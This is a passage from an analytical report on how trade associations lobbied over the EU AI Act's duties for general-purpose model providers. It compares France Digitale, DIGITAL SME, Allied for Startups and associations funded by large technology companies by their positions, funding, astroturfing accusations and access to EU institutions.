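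The French government pushed hard for the same position. According to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, opposition from France, Germany and Italy began to stall the negotiations on 10 November 2023, eight days before the three circulated their joint paper. After the December deal, France and Germany were still among the governments seeking looser requirements in the weeks before member states approved the text on 2 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

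France Digitale's preference for regulating uses was close to the positions that Mistral and the French government later took. But it had coordinated the March statement two months before Mistral launched and eight months before the joint paper, so it can hardly have taken the position on Mistral's behalf. At that time the government's best-known contribution was its 2022 draft, which moved duties up the supply chain. The government later moved towards France Digitale's view, though Mistral's direct lobbying is a more likely cause than the association's work.

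France Digitale's members also have different interests from Mistral's. Noël told the inquiry that some members create technology, such as the cloud company OVH, and others use existing technology to offer a service, such as the medical booking company Doctolib. She later described Mistral as a creator of technology. More than 70% of members say they depend on American products. A duty to document models is a burden for a company like Mistral, but a service company may need the information. An association with both kinds of members has a reason to ask for light rules in general terms and avoid a detailed position on what duties these companies should owe each other.

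### Dependence on large technology companies

France Digitale treated the power of large suppliers as a competition law problem. In 2024 it warned the Autorité de la concurrence about potential price fixing, supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination in the AI chip market, which Nvidia leads. The warnings did not concern model providers. The authority heard Mistral separately in the same inquiry.

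In 2026, Noël criticised large cloud providers more bluntly, calling their free computing and storage credits for startups anti-competitive because they lock customers in. She added that it is hard to confront a company you depend on. The committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked whether France Digitale had sent the finance ministry a paper on the credits to try to weaken a French proposal to limit them, and she said no.

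Noël attributes Europe's digital dependence mainly to a lack of European products, not a lack of regulation. She called for more public investment and for governments to buy more from European companies. DIGITAL SME wanted much the same, but it also saw duties on model providers as protection for small firms that have to use foreign models in the meantime. The recruitment firm, for instance, cannot wait for a European supplier to catch up before documenting its tool.

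In a position dated 26 March 2026, France Digitale called the Digital Omnibus proposal generally beneficial but opposed DIGITAL SME's idea of tying the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other tools. It said companies needed fixed dates to plan, and proposed delaying the rules to the dates in December 2027 and August 2028 that legislators later adopted. It also asked the Commission to publish its guidelines at least six months before the rules took effect and to give startups free, priority access to sandboxes. It requested no change to the duties of general-purpose model providers, which had by then applied for almost eight months.

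## Comparison with associations funded by large technology companies

Four other associations lobbied on the same rules on behalf of much larger companies. BSA | The Software Alliance represents makers of business software. Microsoft created it in 1988, according to the Corporate Europe Observatory report *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). In testimony to the US Senate, BSA listed Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP among its members. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, is one of the ten biggest lobbying spenders in the EU's digital sector, according to *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* in The Brussels Times. DOT Europe calls itself the voice of leading internet companies and has large technology companies on its board. CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

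All four wanted lighter duties on model providers than the Act now imposes. Allied for Startups wanted the same and takes sponsorship from several large technology companies, so its critics call it a front for those companies.

### BSA's letter of September 2022

On 27 September 2022, ten associations led by BSA responded to the French presidency's May draft by urging the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. BSA (2022) said the draft would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI". The associations also warned that it would cover everyone who wrote code that might eventually become part of a general-purpose tool (quoted in Open Future, *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI*, 2022). They thought this would discourage open-source development.

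Their main example, as Tech Monitor reported it, was a tool that extracts information from documents as different as university transcripts and government forms. The developer would have to assess the risks in every sector where a customer might use the tool, and then keep monitoring it, which could conflict with data protection law. Adam Leon Smith, a UK industry representative in the European work on AI standards, replied that such a component can itself cause the harm the Act is meant to prevent, especially when customers use it in ways the developer did not expect. He added that developers could avoid the duties under the latest draft by adding a line or two to their instructions to exclude certain uses.

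Eight days later, DIGITAL SME argued that customers could not comply because they do not know how the developer built the model. BSA had argued that developers could not comply because they do not know how customers will use it. Each was right about part of the problem, but the letter's solution would have left all the product duties with companies like the recruitment firm.

Toffaletti told Schyns that large technology companies had approached some SMEs in the alliance's network and asked them to sign the letter. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for SMEs or startups. Schyns names neither the companies nor the SMEs, so Toffaletti is the only source for the account.

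Allied for Startups did sign. It told Schyns that it forms all its positions in consultation with its member associations and that many European startups would also have to meet the proposed obligations. BSA replied that the rules would hurt both large and small companies, because users would lose access to tools and developers would face requirements that were sometimes technically impossible to meet.

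### What the associations asked for in autumn 2023

A year later, Parliament and the Council had both added general-purpose AI to their drafts, and the associations concentrated on limiting the duties. On 29 September 2023, about 15 of them, including BSA and CCIA, asked negotiators to focus on high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

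DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) appeared on 23 November, five days after France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper. The heads of more than 30 associations signed the statement. They supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency, and said nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". They also wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities among themselves, which would favour large suppliers over customers with ten employees.

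The signatories cited Commission data showing that compliance for one AI product could cost an SME of 50 employees well over €300,000. The recruitment firm has to pay this cost to bring a product to market, whether or not its supplier has duties of its own. The figure is a good argument for lighter product rules but a weak one against duties on model providers, because information from the provider might reduce the cost.

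BSA, CCIA and DOT Europe took a slightly different position in a joint statement with three other associations, which DOT Europe (2023) published on 27 November. They too objected to a "high impact" category, arguing that the proposed criteria had no clear link to risk, and they opposed new copyright requirements. But they asked for the Act to include a formal mechanism for passing information about a model's capabilities and limitations to the companies that deploy it. The enacted Act contains a similar duty to inform downstream companies. Associations of large companies thus accepted in principle the duty that matters most to small firms, although they did not say what should happen to providers that failed to comply.

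| Association | Duties on model providers | Outside assessment, the Code, delays and other demands | Funding or members |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITAL SME | Binding for very large providers | Third-party assessment of very large models; later start for the high-risk rules | Member associations, EU projects, donations |
| Allied for Startups | Opposed | Simpler Code of Practice | Sponsors including Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta |
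| France Digitale | No separate rules for models (March 2023) | Fixed, later dates for the high-risk rules | European companies and investment funds |
| BSA | None (2022); information sharing (2023) | Expert consultation before any "high impact" threshold | Members including Microsoft, IBM and SAP |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Transparency only | Freedom to divide responsibilities among companies | Mostly membership fees |
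| DOT Europe | Information sharing | Same as BSA | Large technology companies on its board |
| CCIA Europe | Information sharing | Same as BSA | European and international technology companies |

DIGITAL SME differs from associations funded by large technology companies more clearly in demanding outside assessment than in supporting duties. It and France Digitale requested delays for high-risk systems, not models. DIGITALEUROPE also welcomed a delay of the high-risk rules. Its *Memorandum* (2025), a budget letter to members dated 11 December, lists the delay among the year's successes, although it was still only a proposal, which the Commission had made three weeks earlier.

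### The dispute over Allied for Startups

Schyns lists Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as sponsors of Allied for Startups. The network says its sponsors have no voting rights, but Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl do not accept this as proof of independence. Their briefing for new members of Parliament, *Is Big Tech Lobbying You?*, lists the network among "astroturfing" associations, meaning groups that pretend to represent small companies while large ones fund them. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence in politics. Their research on funding is useful, but the "astroturfing" label is their own judgement.

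In 2022, three members of the European Parliament, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, made a similar accusation in complaints against eight organisations, including Google, Meta, Amazon, CCIA and Allied for Startups. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, they alleged that large companies had funded and instructed groups that posed as representatives of SMEs without disclosing the connection. They wanted the EU to investigate and, if it confirmed the allegations, to bar the organisations' representatives from its institutions. The complaints concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, not the AI Act. Schyns reports that there had been no public follow-up by February 2023, and the complaints have no known outcome, so they don't establish that the allegations were true.

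A later complaint about money, from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, did lead to a correction. On 10 October 2025, LobbyControl (2025) shared a notice that Allied for Startups had under-reported its lobbying budget for years, and that the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations, had made it correct its entry. The notice included no figures. The network had earlier declared lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for 2020 and the equivalent of three full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*.

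According to the European Ombudsman, the register's secretariat first decides whether such a complaint is admissible, then gives the organisation 20 working days to respond. The correction is therefore better evidence than the accusation alone. But it concerns how much the network spent, not who decided its positions, and such errors are common. In another case, 17 organisations had to correct their spending, and Nestlé had reportedly left out €850,000 a year, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*.

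Allied for Startups also worked openly alongside larger interests in 2025 by joining two statements on the Code of Practice. In the first, the signatories called the draft a step in the right direction but too burdensome, and asked for legal clarity for companies that modify models. Allied for Startups' co-signatories included startup groups from Denmark and Hungary and general industry associations such as Germany's Bitkom, but not BSA, CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE or DOT Europe. In the second, Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement Calling For Simplification of the EU GPAI Code*, the signatories said the draft went beyond the Act and would burden developers, "especially startups".

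The request for clarity served startups that adapt models, and the Commission met it that July with the one-third test in its guidelines. Lighter commitments in the Code would mostly have helped large providers, along with a few startups that train big models. The recruitment firm would have gained nothing and might have received less information from its supplier.

On 23 September 2025, seven weeks after the duties on model providers took effect, Allied for Startups held a policy event in Brussels with OpenAI, one of the companies subject to those duties. According to their paper *Hacktivate AI*, 63 participants in seven groups had under four hours to draft proposals for getting more Europeans to use AI. Two participants worked for the AI Office, which supervises OpenAI's models. The 20 proposals included training accounts, tax credits and a regulatory grace period for companies adopting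 AI for the first time. None would have changed the duties of model providers, and the organisers said that the proposals did not necessarily reflect their views. The event is evidence that the two organisations work closely together. They also share an interest in wider AI adoption, which brings customers to OpenAI and to the startups that build on its models.

Allied for Startups also denied newer claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, as did DIGITALEUROPE, while CCIA declined to comment and DOT Europe did not respond, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

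### Who pays for DIGITAL SME and France Digitale

DIGITAL SME has no comparable list of large technology sponsors, and the watchdogs' briefing does not include it among the astroturf groups. It is also much smaller than DIGITALEUROPE, which expected €9.2 million in income in 2025. About €6.8 million of that was to come from membership fees and €1.3 million from external projects. DIGITAL SME's gross margin (roughly, its income minus what it bought from others) rose from €0.8 million in 2022 to about €1.4 million in 2024, according to Signumi's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*. These accounts do not show where the income came from.

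The European DIGITAL SME Alliance does some of its work through EU projects. Its *DIGITAL SME joins standICT2026* describes a three-year project in which it helps small firms take part in writing technical standards. It also organises training for EUSAiR, a project on regulatory sandboxes for AI, according to EUSAiR's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*. The Alliance asks for donations and belongs to the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against the terms of large app stores.

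A critic could treat this money the way the watchdogs treat sponsorship. In 2025 DIGITAL SME, which had project work on both standards and sandboxes, asked for the high-risk rules to wait until both were ready. The projects may well have made the alliance more aware of the delays, and it has a financial interest in more work of this kind. But the projects do not explain its demand for binding duties on large model providers, because those duties would bring it no project money. That demand fits the interests of its members, most of which are customers of those providers.

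The best evidence about France Digitale is Noël's sworn testimony that all its member companies have their headquarters in Europe. This rules out Google or Microsoft as members, but not as event sponsors or partners. France Digitale is therefore a useful but imperfect comparison for Allied for Startups.

### Does the money explain the positions?

Organisations funded by technology companies often object to being judged by their funding. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, called inferences from its funding "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" in a reply quoted in SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. The foundation is right that funding cannot show whether an argument is sound. The 45% figure from the startup survey was poor evidence for reasons unrelated to sponsorship. But legislators also treat an association's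 view as information about what its members want, and the source of its funding matters for that purpose.

The evidence is stronger for ACT | The App Association, which says it represents app developers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Apple provides more than half of ACT's funding and that ACT has repeatedly intervened in competition cases on Apple's side, against developers' interests. The share of Allied for Startups' income that comes from sponsors is not public, and on general-purpose AI, startups that trained models had different interests from those that rented them.

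Organisations not sponsored by large technology companies also opposed rules for models. France Digitale and other startup associations did so in March 2023, as did Mistral and three governments that autumn. Mistral had American connections, including an investment from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but as a model builder it had its own reason to oppose such rules. Sponsorship is therefore not needed to explain the position of Allied for Startups. The comparison does not rule out sponsor influence, however, because France Digitale's position was milder, and Hub France IA, another association partly concerned with startups, accepted duties scaled to the provider's size.

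Similar positions are weak evidence of control. In October 2023 Microsoft told governments that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Two months later DIGITAL SME also asked for the largest models to be regulated and the rest deregulated. This overlap does not suggest that Microsoft controlled DIGITAL SME, which had advised its members against signing the BSA letter. The two also disagreed about outside checks, since Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the text. Allied for Startups opposed duties on models more flatly in October 2023 than BSA, CCIA and DOT Europe did a month later, which is hard to explain if it was only repeating its sponsors' views.

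Sponsors can influence an association without dictating its positions. They may support a group that already agrees with them, and their money then pays for staff, events and letters that a poorer group with a different view cannot afford. The rule that sponsors have no vote does not prevent this. An association with three lobbyists also has to consider what it would lose if a large sponsor left. A better test of independence would be how an association acts when sponsors and startups clearly disagree, for example over the free credits that large cloud companies give startups, which Noël has criticised. Similar public criticism by Allied for Startups of its own sponsors would be good evidence of its independence.

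### Access to the institutions

Large companies also had ample direct access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI registered by members of the European Parliament in 2023, up to 12 October, of which 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations. For senior Commission officials, the figure was 84 out of 97 (87%). Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, two fewer than all civil society organisations combined.

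These counts cover AI in general, and the researchers found the Parliament meetings by searching meeting descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence". Most members did not have to register their meetings. The industry category also includes all kinds of trade associations, so a meeting with DIGITAL SME would count towards the 67%. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complains on its campaign page, *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying*, that large companies have far more lobbying power than SMEs. The Google figure supports that complaint better than the totals do.

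Access also does not prove influence. In October 2023, negotiators were considering regular checks of the most capable models by independent auditors. Microsoft had argued against references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act leaves the evaluation to the providers. Lobbying could explain this result, but so could opposition from France, Germany and Italy. The lobbying failed on a larger point, because the Act contains binding duties and a "high impact" tier. BSA, CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe had all objected to such a tier two weeks before the deal.
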